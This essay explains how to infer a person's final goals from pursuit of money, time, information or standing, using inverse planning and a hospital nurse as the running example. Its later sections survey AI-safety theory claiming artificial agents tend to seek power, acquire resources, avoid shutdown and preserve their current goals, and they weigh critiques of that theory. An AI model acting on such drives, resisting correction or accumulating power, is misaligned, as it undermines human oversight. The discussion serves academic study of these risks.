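# What seeking money, time, information or standing reveals about a person's final goals

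## Ends, means and guessing a person's goals from what they do

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake, and a means is something a person wants because it helps to get something else. The distinction has spread from moral philosophy to psychology, economics and machine learning, where writers often speak of "terminal" and "instrumental" goals. Money is the usual example of a means. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, grouped wealth with flutes and other instruments, which people choose for the sake of something else.

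A rough way to tell a means from an end is to ask whether the person would still want it if it could no longer lead to anything else. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a shopper who wants chocolate, so decides to drive to the supermarket and pockets the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, the shopper no longer has a reason to take the keys or drive there, but would presumably still like some chocolate.

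One thing can be both an end and a means. In *The Republic Book II*, Plato has Glaucon sort goods into three classes. People welcome harmless pleasures for themselves alone. They want knowledge, sight and health both for themselves and for what these bring. They put up with exercise, medical care and the various ways of making money, which are disagreeable but do them good. Aristotle put honour, which is close to social standing, in the mixed group because people would choose it even if nothing came of it, but also choose it because they expect it to make them happy. He called only happiness "final" in the strictest sense, since nobody chooses it for the sake of anything else. The looser sense, in which a person can have many final ends and some are also useful, is the one that matters for inferring goals from behaviour.

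A person's final end, something they want for its own sake, may have little worth in itself. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. The question here is only what people want.

Ana, a hypothetical nurse, accepts every extra paid shift her short-staffed hospital offers. She might want the money for a flat, a long trip, retirement at fifty or her brother's debts. She might like working on the ward at night and be willing to do it for less, or she might just like having money. A colleague who sees only the rota wonders what the shifts show about what Ana ultimately wants.

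### Running a plan backwards

When Ana plans, she works out which action best serves her goals, given how her world works. In inverse planning, an observer infers her goals from her actions by asking which goals would have made those actions a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this everyday habit into a calculation and compared the results with people's guesses.

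The calculation starts with a list of candidate goals. For each one the observer asks how probable the person's actions would be if that were the goal. The observer then weighs the answer by the prior probability of the goal, meaning how likely it seemed before anyone saw the actions. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the two:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

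The sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every goal on the list and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (Baker and colleagues also make each term depend on the environment, since the same step can be clever in one maze and silly in another.)

The middle term needs a theory of how people choose. If people always took the best available action, a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Researchers therefore mostly use the softmax rule, under which people choose better actions more often, but not always:

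$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(a')}}$$

Here $Q_g(a)$ is a score for how well things can be expected to go after action $a$, judged by goal $g$. The sum runs over all the actions open to the person. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses high-scoring actions. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so behaviour carries no information about goals. As $\beta$ grows, the probability that the person chooses the best action approaches 1.

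Some made-up numbers show the machinery at work. Suppose Ana's colleague considers just three goals: buying a flat, taking a long trip, and singing in a choir that meets on Saturdays. The hospital offers a Saturday shift. For the flat and for the trip, accepting scores 2 points higher than declining; for the choir it scores 1 point lower. With $\beta = 1$, the softmax rule and Bayes' rule give these figures once Ana says yes:

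| Goal | Before | Chance of accepting, given the goal | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% | 88% | 58% |
| Long trip | 30% | 88% | 35% |
| Choir | 20% | 27% | 7% |

The choir is now much less likely. The flat and the trip are both more likely, but the flat is still five-thirds as likely as the trip.

Inferring a person's goals from their actions requires a starting probability for each possible goal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which describes a system that infers goals from written descriptions, gives a higher starting probability to goals that are easier to reach. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which applies the method to animated characters, every hypothesis starts out equally likely and the probabilities change after each move. Exact inference also takes more computation as the number of possible goals grows, according to *Infinite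 Ends from Finite Samples* (2024). This matters because the list of things a person might want has no obvious end.

### Likelihood ratios and bits

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival, regardless of what the observer believed beforehand. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

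A drawer holds equal numbers of fair coins and trick coins with heads on both sides. Someone takes out a coin at random, tosses it, and gets heads. A trick coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so the likelihood ratio is $1 \div \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$ in favour of the trick coin. The new odds are the old odds times this ratio, so the odds that the coin is a trick coin rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

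A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The toss does this to the fair coins. If someone had tossed every coin in the drawer, about half of the fair ones would have come up tails and been ruled out, while all the trick ones would have remained. The base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio gives its value in bits, so a ratio of 2 is one bit and a ratio of 8 is three. A ratio of 1, where both hypotheses predicted the observation equally well, is zero bits.

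In the table above, Ana's yes favours the flat over the choir by 88 to 27, a ratio of about 3.3, or 1.7 bits of evidence. It doesn't help distinguish the flat from the trip, where the ratio is 1, or 0 bits.

### Do people reason like this?

People's actions reveal their goals to some extent, at least in simple settings. Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers from MIT's subject pool short animations of a dot moving through a small maze. They told the volunteers that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each destination was. The 99 clips varied the position of C, the shape of a wall in the middle, and the route.

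While the dot followed roughly the shortest path to both A and B, people judged the two goals about equally likely. Once it had passed the wall, a single step towards A or B was enough for them to tell which was the goal. In other clips, the wall had a gap. If the dot went around the wall when it could have cut through the gap to reach B, people judged B less likely before the dot had turned towards either goal. They were evidently comparing its path with the one a traveller to B would have taken, which is the central idea of inverse planning.

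The researchers compared the predictions of several versions of the model with people's ratings. The version that fitted best let the dot occasionally change its destination, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). A version with one fixed goal reached 0.82. Another version reached 0.93 by letting the dot have a subgoal, a place to visit on the way to somewhere else, which is the maze's equivalent of a means. A crude rule that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.96, so the high correlations alone are weaker support for inverse planning than they seem. Better evidence comes from clips in which the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier route was not. In those clips, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the earlier route, and the crude rule did not predict this.

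In a second experiment, another 16 volunteers saw a whole path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model again scored highest, at 0.95, followed by the crude rule at 0.91. The fixed-goal and subgoal versions scored below 0.6.

Ana's case is harder. The maze had only three destinations, each marked with a letter, and the models were built on the assumption that the dot knew the maze. Real people may act on false beliefs, and an observer who forgets this will misread them. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the walker knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a stroll, when they actually wanted a drink.

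The softmax rule accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. They analysed her choices with inverse reinforcement learning, the version of inverse planning that infers from behaviour what a person finds rewarding. One program assumed that she chose well apart from softmax noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second program, run on the same choices, allowed that she might give too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

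### Reward and value

Two terms from computer science, reward and value, make the distinction between ends and means precise. A reward function formally states how good each situation is in itself for the person. A situation's value is the reward the person can expect from that point onward, so it includes what the situation leads to. A Vanderbilt University course (2019) describes reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run.

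Suppose Ana is saving for a week at the sea, which has a reward of 10 for her. An extra night shift has a reward of −2 because it is tiring, and a full wallet has a reward of 0 because holding banknotes does nothing for her. If the trip is certain, the full wallet has a value of 10 and the shift has a value of 8, which is −2 for the night plus the 10 it leads to. If there is an even chance that the trip falls through and nothing replaces it, the wallet's value drops to 5, while its reward stays at 0. Something with high value and no reward, as the full wallet can be, is the formal counterpart of a pure means.

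(The exact formula varies. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, count each reward relative to the long-run average, which keeps the total finite when life in the model never stops.)

People choose by value, which makes their final goals hard for an observer to infer. The score $Q$ in the softmax rule includes everything the person believes an action will lead to. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses a similar model of human choice, in which a person comparing two courses of events counts both the rewards along the way and what they believe will follow. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case they have a low reward and a high value. If she enjoys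 vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she is only looking after her health, it should find her a healthier ice cream.

The colleague who studies Ana's rota has the same difficulty. Ana's accepting paid work is weak evidence of her final ends, because a great many different ends would lead a sensible person to accept it. The colleague may also not notice how little the rota shows, and may settle on the obvious answer, that money is her final end, because she takes every shift that pays.

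## Why money, time, information and standing serve almost any end

Extra pay would bring Ana closer to the flat, the trip, early retirement or clearing her brother's debts. A common means is something that helps a person achieve almost any final goal, in most of the situations they are likely to face. Writers on artificial intelligence call pursuing a common means a "convergent instrumental subgoal".

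Value, which counts what a situation leads to, makes this definition exact. Let $V_g(s)$ be the value of situation $s$ to a person whose final end is $g$, and let $s+m$ be the same situation with some more of the thing $m$ added. Then $m$ is a common means if

$$V_g(s+m) > V_g(s)$$

for almost every end $g$ on a list of possible ends, and in most situations $s$. Whether something counts therefore depends on the list, and "almost every" is vague until someone counts the ends.

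The formula also leaves out what a person gives up to get $m$, because it compares two situations that differ only in $m$. For the choir, accepting the Saturday shift scored 1 point lower than declining it. Suppose a singer would gain 1 point by spending the pay on lessons and lose 2 by missing rehearsal. Money then helps with all three ends on the colleague's list, even though a singer would turn this shift down.

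### From Hobbes to artificial agents

Thomas Hobbes came close to this definition in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he defined a person's power as their "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". An apparent good is whatever the person takes to be good, so the definition doesn't specify their ends. Hobbes called some powers natural, such as strength, good looks and prudence. He called others instrumental, such as riches, reputation and friends, because people acquire them through their natural powers or by luck and then use them to acquire more. He compared the growth of power to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

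In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributed to all mankind a "restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He thought some people hope for greater pleasures than they have had, but others who would be content with moderate power may go on acquiring more because they can't otherwise secure what they have. So someone who keeps saving with no obvious stopping point may have quite modest ends.

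In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it or what they want from life. This leaves them little basis for choosing. After fellow philosopher Allan Gibbard objected to an early version of the veil, Rawls decided that he had to include a theory of what is good for people. The result was "primary goods", means that serve almost any end.

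In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls argues that a rational person wants primary goods "whatever else he wants", because having more of them generally helps people carry out their plans. The main social primary goods are rights, liberties and opportunities, and income and wealth. Rawls also included a sense of one's own worth, the item on his list closest to social standing, partly because David Diamond had complained that he ignored status.

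The freedom to practise a religion or to cross the street, to use Garnett's examples, has specific value, which comes from what it lets a person do. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), an interview about his work, the political philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom also has "non-specific" value, which doesn't depend on the worth of any particular thing a person is free to do. When freedom is a means to other goods whatever a person's plans, its value is both instrumental and non-specific.

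Money is useful in much the same way. In *Freedom and Money*, G. A. Cohen argues against Isaiah Berlin that poor people are unfree to do many things that others are free to do. If Cohen is right, Ana becomes free to do more things each time she is paid, including things she will never do.

Economists study a related "preference for flexibility", the wish to keep many options open because one doesn't yet know what one will want. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, draws on that work to measure freedom, though he also treats freedom as partly valuable in itself. Ana may be saving before she has decided what for, in which case the colleague's question about which end the money serves has no settled answer yet.

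Stephen Omohundro applied the idea to machines. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives.

Nick Bostrom argued in 2012, about intelligent agents in general, that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates, including staying alive, resources, information and keeping one's options open. He suggests that most of them are forms of power, much as Hobbes did.

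Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims. The first is that some things would help with most goals. The second, which doesn't follow from the first, is that most agents will pursue those things. Thorstad has no doubt that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A person has many ends, and a means to one can damage another. The definition of a common means above covers only the first claim. To predict what people will do, an observer also has to know how much the means would damage their other ends.

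### What each of the four turns into

Money, time, information and standing are useful because people can turn them into other things, though some are much easier to convert than others.

Of the four, money is the easiest to exchange for other things. It is fungible, meaning that one banknote does as well as another, and it comes in amounts small enough for a coffee and large enough for a house. It also buys other people's work, which can free up time. If Ana pays a cleaner, for example, she has Thursday evening free. But she can't buy a friend for her trip, only hire a companion, because friendship that is paid for is no longer friendship. She can pay a singing teacher but still has to practise. The law forbids other purchases, such as votes. Money can help to win friends, depending on how people use it. Hobbes thought that riches were power only when joined with liberality, because generosity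 brings friends and servants, while a rich miser attracts envy.

None of the lists above includes time by name, although in one respect it is more widely useful than money, because almost every end takes time to enjoy as well as to reach. Ana can borrow the money for a week at the sea, but she still needs a free week. People can also exchange time for money if someone is hiring, or use it to learn a skill, sleep or be with others.

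Time's great weakness is that nobody can store it. A free hour on Tuesday doesn't help someone whose choir meets on Saturday, and an unused hour is gone. People can get around this a little by moving chores, such as cooking on Sunday for the whole week, but they can't set aside spare afternoons at thirty and use them at seventy. The closest they can come is to work now, save the pay and retire early, which means trading time for money and later trading that money for time.

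Information helps by improving choices, and most of it improves only a few. Suppose Ana is choosing between two flats at the same price. One is dry and worth 10 to her, the other is damp and worth 2, and she can't tell which is which. If she picks blindly, she can expect

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 6.$$

A surveyor's report that identifies the damp flat lets her take the dry one for certain, so it is worth up to 4 to her. It is worth nothing to a colleague who wants to travel, unless they can sell it. Knowing how to read, how to do arithmetic or whom to ask is a common means in the full sense because it serves almost any end, while a survey of one flat serves very few.

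Information is also hard to turn into standing when other people can't judge it. Hobbes counted the sciences as "small power" because only those who have learned a science can recognise it in somebody else. He observed that craftsmen got the credit for the fortifications and engines of war they made, although mathematics was the true source of these works.

Standing gets a person help from others. In Hobbes's account, a reputation for power draws people who need protection, and people are more willing to be governed by someone they think prudent. On Ana's ward, a good name might get her first pick of the shifts, a sympathetic hearing when she makes a mistake, and a warm reference. These benefits depend on the people who hold the good opinion, so her name on the ward is no use to her in a town where nobody knows the hospital. Hobbes noted that nobility is power only in states that give nobles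 privileges, and that a good general is valued highly in war and little in peace, because other people decide what he is worth.

The four goods also differ in what happens when a person keeps them, gives them away or uses them:

| | Can a person save it for later? | Can a person hand it over? | Does using it use it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, apart from inflation | Yes | Yes |
| Time | No | Only by doing something for someone | Yes, and so does not using it |
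| Information | Yes, until it goes out of date | Yes, and the giver keeps it too | No, though a secret may lose its worth |
| Standing | For a while, with upkeep | Hardly, except by vouching for someone | Sometimes, as when a person calls in a favour |

None of this gives a single ranking from most to least useful. If one job pays more and another leaves more evenings free, which job is more useful to a person depends on what they want. Tarsney proves more generally that no common means, including power, ranks every set of options an agent might face. Rawls had the same trouble combining his primary goods into one index. To solve it, he took the standpoint of the least advantaged group and asked which mixture it would be rational for them to prefer, and he admitted that this relied on intuitive estimates.

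### Staying alive, violins and freedom from pain

Staying alive appears near money on most lists of things that serve almost any end. Tarsney repeats the field's stock joke that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Money makes most plans go better, whereas being alive is a condition for carrying out nearly any plan, and it doesn't come in amounts that a person can spend. A parent who dies to save a child is an exception, since they may achieve exactly what they wanted. Ana's colleague learns even less about her ends from seeing her look both ways before crossing the road than from her rota.

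A violin lies at the other extreme. It is a means to few ends besides playing music. Its owner can sell it for money, but that is slow and inconvenient. Many things fall between a violin and a banknote. A driving licence helps with many ends, a nursing qualification with fewer, and a key to the hospital's linen cupboard with hardly any.

Nearly everyone wants freedom from pain, mostly for its own sake. Someone with toothache would want the pain to stop even if they had nothing planned for the rest of the day. Freedom from pain is also useful, because pain makes it hard to work or think, so it belongs in the mixed class that Plato's Glaucon describes, of goods we want both for themselves and for their results. Nearly everyone wants it because people are alike in what they find unpleasant, whereas nearly everyone wants money because it helps people with different aims. An observer who sees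 only that a thing is popular can't tell which explanation applies.

### Do common means favour some ways of life?

In 1973 the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz each objected that Rawls's primary goods favour some ways of life over others. Income, for example, helps a person who wants to build a business, collect paintings or see the world far more than it helps one who wants to live simply among neighbours who do the same. A society that measures how well off people are by their income may claim to be neutral between these two kinds of life, but its measure favours the first kind.

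A monk under a vow of poverty is a hard case for the claim that people want money whatever else they want. Owning nothing is part of his final end, so an inheritance in his own name would be a problem for him. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the same kind of exception among machines, a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The monk still needs the other common means, namely time for prayer, knowledge of the liturgy, and enough of the abbot's trust to be put in charge of the monastery's bees. His monastery also needs money for the roof, even if he may not own any.

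A defender of primary goods can answer that the monk loses nothing by having the option of money, since he can refuse it or give it away. That is a fair answer as long as money is all that is on offer and refusing it is easy. (What a refusal tells an observer is a separate matter.)

More money and standing don't always help a person who wants only to be left alone. Some money helps, because it buys a cottage, a high hedge and freedom from an employer, but too much attracts relatives and salesmen. The recluse can also use enough standing for the neighbours to think them harmless. Excess standing is worse than excess money, because it consists of what other people think and the recluse can't simply give it up. The right to refuse wealth doesn't help if everyone else grows rich and builds on the quiet land next door. Because the same good can be a means in small amounts and an obstacle in large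 ones, the definition of a common means has to specify the situation as well as the end.

In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls conceded that his first account left unclear whether something is a primary good purely because of facts about human psychology or also because of a moral ideal of the person. His new account relies on the ideal and defines primary goods by what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life, "as opposed to their preferences and desires". Such citizens have the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue their own view of a good life.

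This reply handles the monk's case fairly well. Whatever he wants now, as a citizen he needs the liberty both to take his vow and to leave. If he changes his mind at fifty and leaves with no savings, he will also need an income. The reply is weaker against someone who rejects the ideal itself and sees no value in being able to revise a way of life. Carter reports that the philosopher Hillel Steiner regards even Rawls's thin assumption, that more primary goods are better than fewer, as a cop-out in a theory of justice.

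The reply drops the part of the claim that would help someone work out what people want. A claim about what citizens need doesn't predict what they will seek, and the monk may need an income in Rawls's sense for forty years without once trying to get one. Ana's colleague has to rely on the older, psychological claim, which is true of most people but not all.

How much the exceptions matter depends on which ends are on the list. Carter makes a similar point about concepts in political philosophy. He calls a concept value-neutral if it doesn't imply that one position in a given set is better than the others, and says this neutrality is a matter of degree that depends on the size of the set. Money is close to neutral between buying a flat, taking a long trip, retiring early and paying off a brother's debts. It is less neutral once the list includes keeping a vow of poverty, but Ana's colleague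 has no reason to give that possibility much weight for a nurse who takes every paid shift.

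## For how many goals is the common means the best choice?

On a free weekend Ana takes a train, and her colleague notices which one. One train runs only to a lake. The other runs to a junction, where passengers can change for the coast, the mountains or the city. The colleague has no idea where Ana likes to go, and so considers each of the four places equally likely to be her favourite. The tickets cost the same, and Ana cares only about where she ends up.

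The junction train is best for three of the four possible favourites. If Ana boards it, the colleague's four possibilities shrink to three, which is worth

$$\log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.42 \text{ bits.}$$

If she boards the lake train, the colleague can narrow four possibilities to one, gaining 2 bits of information. If she boards the junction train, the colleague can rule out only the lake, and the coast, the mountains and the city remain equally likely, at one third each.

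If the junction led to 31 places instead of three, boarding the junction train would give about 0.05 bits of evidence and boarding the lake train would give 5 bits. The strength of the evidence depends on the share of possible goals for which the action is best. Money is like the junction, and several researchers have tried to count the goals it would serve, mostly to predict what artificial agents with unknown goals would do.

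### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied ideal planners, who always take the best action for their goals. A goal in their model is a reward function, and the world is a set of situations linked by actions. They took up the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals and turned it into a number, which they write in capitals. To find the POWER of a situation, take many reward functions, work out the best value a planner could achieve from that situation under each one, and average the results:

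$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions $R$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of situation $s$ to a planner with reward function $R$ who makes no mistakes from then on. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later, so a patient planner has a $\gamma$ near 1. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the planner is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

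Suppose each of the four places has a reward drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and Ana stays wherever she ends up. The lake then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. At the junction she can pick the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. (The best of $n$ such draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so a fourth destination would raise the figure only to 4/5.)

These numbers depend on which reward functions are averaged. If all of those functions favour the lake, the lake has the most POWER, even though it is a dead end. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most goals" that didn't depend on picking a convenient set.

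### Shuffling the rewards

The count can start from any reward function. If the lake is worth 10 to Ana, the coast 6, the mountains 3 and the city 0, those four numbers can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways, each of which is a reward function. The lake gets the 10 in 6 of them and a place beyond the junction gets it in the other 18, so the junction train is best three times as often. Any four different numbers give the same result. An action tends to be optimal, in the paper's sense, if it is best for at least as many of these reward functions as the alternative is, whatever the starting numbers.

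The proof relies on a swap. Exchanging the lake's number with the coast's turns every deal in which the lake train was best into one in which the junction train is best. No two deals turn into the same one, so the lake train can't be best in more deals than the junction train. The proof requires only that one branch's options include a copy of the other's. The junction branch contains three copies of the lake, so its train is best in three times as many deals. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) sets lower limits on the size of the majority and finds that it grows with the amount of power at stake.

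The copy has to be exact, which is a demanding condition. The version of the theorem that applies most widely assumes a perfectly patient planner who cares only about average reward in the long run, so what happens on the way doesn't matter. At the other extreme, if Ana cared only about the next stop, she would compare the lake with the junction's waiting room, and with random rewards she would take the junction train half the time instead of three quarters. Turner and colleagues also have a theorem for planners in between, but it requires the two branches to match step by step, and they call its conditions hard to satisfy. Irregular chance events can also rule out an exact copy. For example, if every train from the junction sometimes ended up somewhere unplanned, none of the destinations would match the lake exactly.

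Games often meet the theorems' conditions. If Pac-Man walks into a ghost, the game ends on a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings possible. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score. Turner and colleagues caution that this does not prove that very capable AI systems will seek power, and Thorstad argues that such theorems do not establish the strong claim people want them to support.

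### When the more powerful choice suits fewer goals

The action that gives a person more POWER can be optimal for fewer goals. An appendix to the paper, which Turner also includes in his thesis, gives an example in which rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1. One action leads to a situation with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a situation with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only one third of the goals.

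A railway can have the same numbers. Ana can take a slow train, which stops at a fishing village before the coast and the mountains, or an express, which skips the village and reaches the other two sooner. The best of the slow train's three stops is worth 3/4 on average, and the best of the express's two is worth 2/3. But Ana needs the slow train only if the village is her favourite, and the probability of that is one in three. Otherwise, if she minds the delay even slightly, she should take the express.

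The two measures differ because POWER counts how much each goal gains, while the share of goals counts only which action is best for each goal, even if by a small margin. People who love the villages gain a lot from the slow train, and everyone else loses a few minutes by taking it. The share is the relevant measure for guessing Ana's goals. Boarding the slow train gives about 1.6 bits of information about them and boarding the express about 0.6, so here the choice that keeps more options open also reveals more.

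Earning money can also be an indirect way to reach a goal. A parent who wants long evenings with the children can have them without working overtime, so a parent who does work overtime gives some evidence of wanting something else. Money would help with nearly all goals, but the observer also has to ask for how many of them it is the best means.

### Which choices random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tests Bostrom's thesis about common means with an imaginary agent called Sia, whose desires he picks at random. She has a degree of desire for each complete way the world might go, including her own actions. Gallow assumes that the expected strength of her desire is the same for every world, that her desire is as likely to be above that level as below it by any given amount, and that her desire for one world is independent of her desire for any other.

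Under these assumptions, when Sia compares any two options in a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one offers her resources, technology or survival. With three or more options, though, the odds of ranking first can differ, and Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance. The value of an option with a certain result is a single random draw, while the value of a gamble over several results is an average of several draws. Averages vary less, so options that leave less to chance are more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. The effect can be small. In one illustration with three options, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

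Gallow also proves that in a one-off decision among $n$ options, Sia chooses any given option with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. With three options, no option can have more than a 50% chance, so whichever one she takes gives at least one bit of information about her desires. That is more than the junction train gave. But this information is about her desires over whole histories, and her choice may show only that she likes the act itself.

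The result changes when one choice leads to another. Gallow imagines a game with a prize for each day, in which Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting, so she will very probably wait. If there are four prizes and she has to take one of them, she waits on the first day with a probability of 3/4, and the game has the same structure as the railway junction example. Gallow accepts that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. He also finds that she is biased towards keeping her present desires, for much the same reason. In his example, an agent who keeps her desires can pick whichever of two results she prefers, while an agent who changes them gets the one result her new desires pick. Each of these three results is equally likely to be the best by her present desires,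 so she keeps them with a probability of 2/3.

A lean towards more choices can favour risking death. Gallow offers Sia a game of Russian roulette. She can stop, which is safe and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six risk of death, and then face the same choice again if she survives. More plans begin with pulling the trigger than with stopping, so random desires mostly favour pulling it. This happens only because Sia's desires treat stopping after two rounds and stopping after three as unrelated outcomes, which almost nobody's desires do.

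When Gallow posted an early draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, for comments, Jeremy Gillen objected to comparing just one plan with another and argued for looking at how many of the best plans include a given step. He imagined an agent that can either make a million small changes to the world or spend its first step on better technology and then make 999,999 changes, each ten times as large. Given any one plan of each kind, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. But nearly all the best plans might begin with the technology.

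Gallow had already granted that more plans begin with a step that opens up choices. But he noted that such plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and said he had no idea which effect would be larger in an example like this. He thought critics should object instead to how he distributed probability over desires.

Gillen's way of counting is the right one for inferring goals. Ana's colleague sees only an extra shift, which is the first step of a great many plans. That step can be very common even if no single plan, such as working extra shifts until March and then buying the flat above the bakery, is especially likely.

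### Options that nobody can rank without knowing the ends

Turner and colleagues count shuffles, and Gallow assumes independent desires. Tarsney assumes less: that no outcome gets special treatment, that no pattern of desires is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Under these assumptions, if one path offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. Free information fits this description, because someone who learns a fact can always ignore it and act as before. Money fits only if the case is heavily idealised, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

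Tarsney's proof that no common means ranks every set of options uses choices of that mixed kind. A hospital that assigns each nurse to one of four wards by lottery can illustrate it. Each nurse may choose one of two privileges. She can cross out one ward and have an equal chance of each of the other three, or she can put three tickets in the draw for one ward and one for each of the others, six in all.

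A nurse who would be happy on any ward but one is certain to be happy if she crosses that ward out, but with the extra tickets she still has a one-in-six chance of landing there. A nurse who would be happy on only one ward has a one-in-three chance of getting it if she crosses out another, and a one-in-two chance with the extra tickets.

| | Cross out a ward | Extra tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Happy on any ward but one | 100% | 83% |
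| Happy on one ward only | 33% | 50% |

Nearly all nurses will cross out a ward if nearly all are easy to please, but will take the tickets if nearly all are hard to please. Neither assumption favours any particular ward, so both are reasonable when we don't know what a nurse wants. We therefore can't say which privilege gives her more power, in a sense that would predict her choice, until we know how choosy nurses are.

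Outside hospitals too, an easily pleased person has most use for protection against the worst, such as insurance and sick pay, while someone set on one rare thing has most use for whatever raises the odds of getting it. Tarsney thinks that predictions based on power-seeking work best for agents with a real chance of near-total power, which would be attractive under almost any goals. They may be of little use in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people fall far short of that and seeking power can mean giving up "a quiet, carefree, private life".

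### From ideal agents to people

People don't always choose the best means to their goals, but the counting argument can still apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to choosers that aren't optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect their choices. In one of its examples, a chooser takes option A if its setting is 1 and option B if it is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. It optimises nothing, yet five of its six settings lead to B. The argument fails for a chooser that takes A whatever its setting is. For example, if a nurse accepts every shift out of habit and would do so whatever her goals were, we can't infer anything about her goals from her shifts.

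People also don't know all their options. Turner and colleagues point out that some lottery ticket would win, but nobody would say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win the lottery. They suggest measuring power by the best plan the person knows of. By this measure, money Ana doesn't know how to use adds little to her power until she learns what it could do.

A harder problem is that people's ends aren't random. Counting shuffles gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others. Suppose the colleague knows that half the hospital's staff like the lake best. The junction train is then best for only half of them, and boarding it gives one bit of information instead of 0.42. If only one in twenty likes the lake best, boarding the junction train gives 0.07 bits and boarding the lake train 4.3. The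 formal work supplies only the railway map, which is the same in both cases, so the colleague has to learn from other people how common each end is.

People also have more than one goal. A reward function can represent several at once by rewarding several places, but a list of rival single goals can't. Suppose Ana has two favourites among the four places, likes them equally, and can visit only one this weekend. There are six possible pairs. In three of them, both favourites lie beyond the junction, so she takes the junction train. The other three include the lake, and she tosses a coin. She still takes the junction train with a probability of 3/4, but that choice no longer rules out the lake. The probability that the lake is one of her favourites falls from a half to a third, whereas with a single favourite it fell from a quarter to zero. In the same way, if Ana works on Saturday, she may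 still want to sing in the choir.

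## Why seeking a common means says little about the end

The case against reading Ana's ends off the rota fits into a short argument:

1. More money would help with nearly every end that Ana might have.
2. People seek what helps with their ends.
3. So Ana would be about equally likely to accept a paid shift whichever end she had.
4. An observation favours one hypothesis over a rival only if it was more probable under that hypothesis than under the rival.

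If this is right, a nurse's accepting a shift can't be strong evidence for one end over another. The argument works for most of the ends she is likely to have, though the step to equal probabilities is weaker than it looks.

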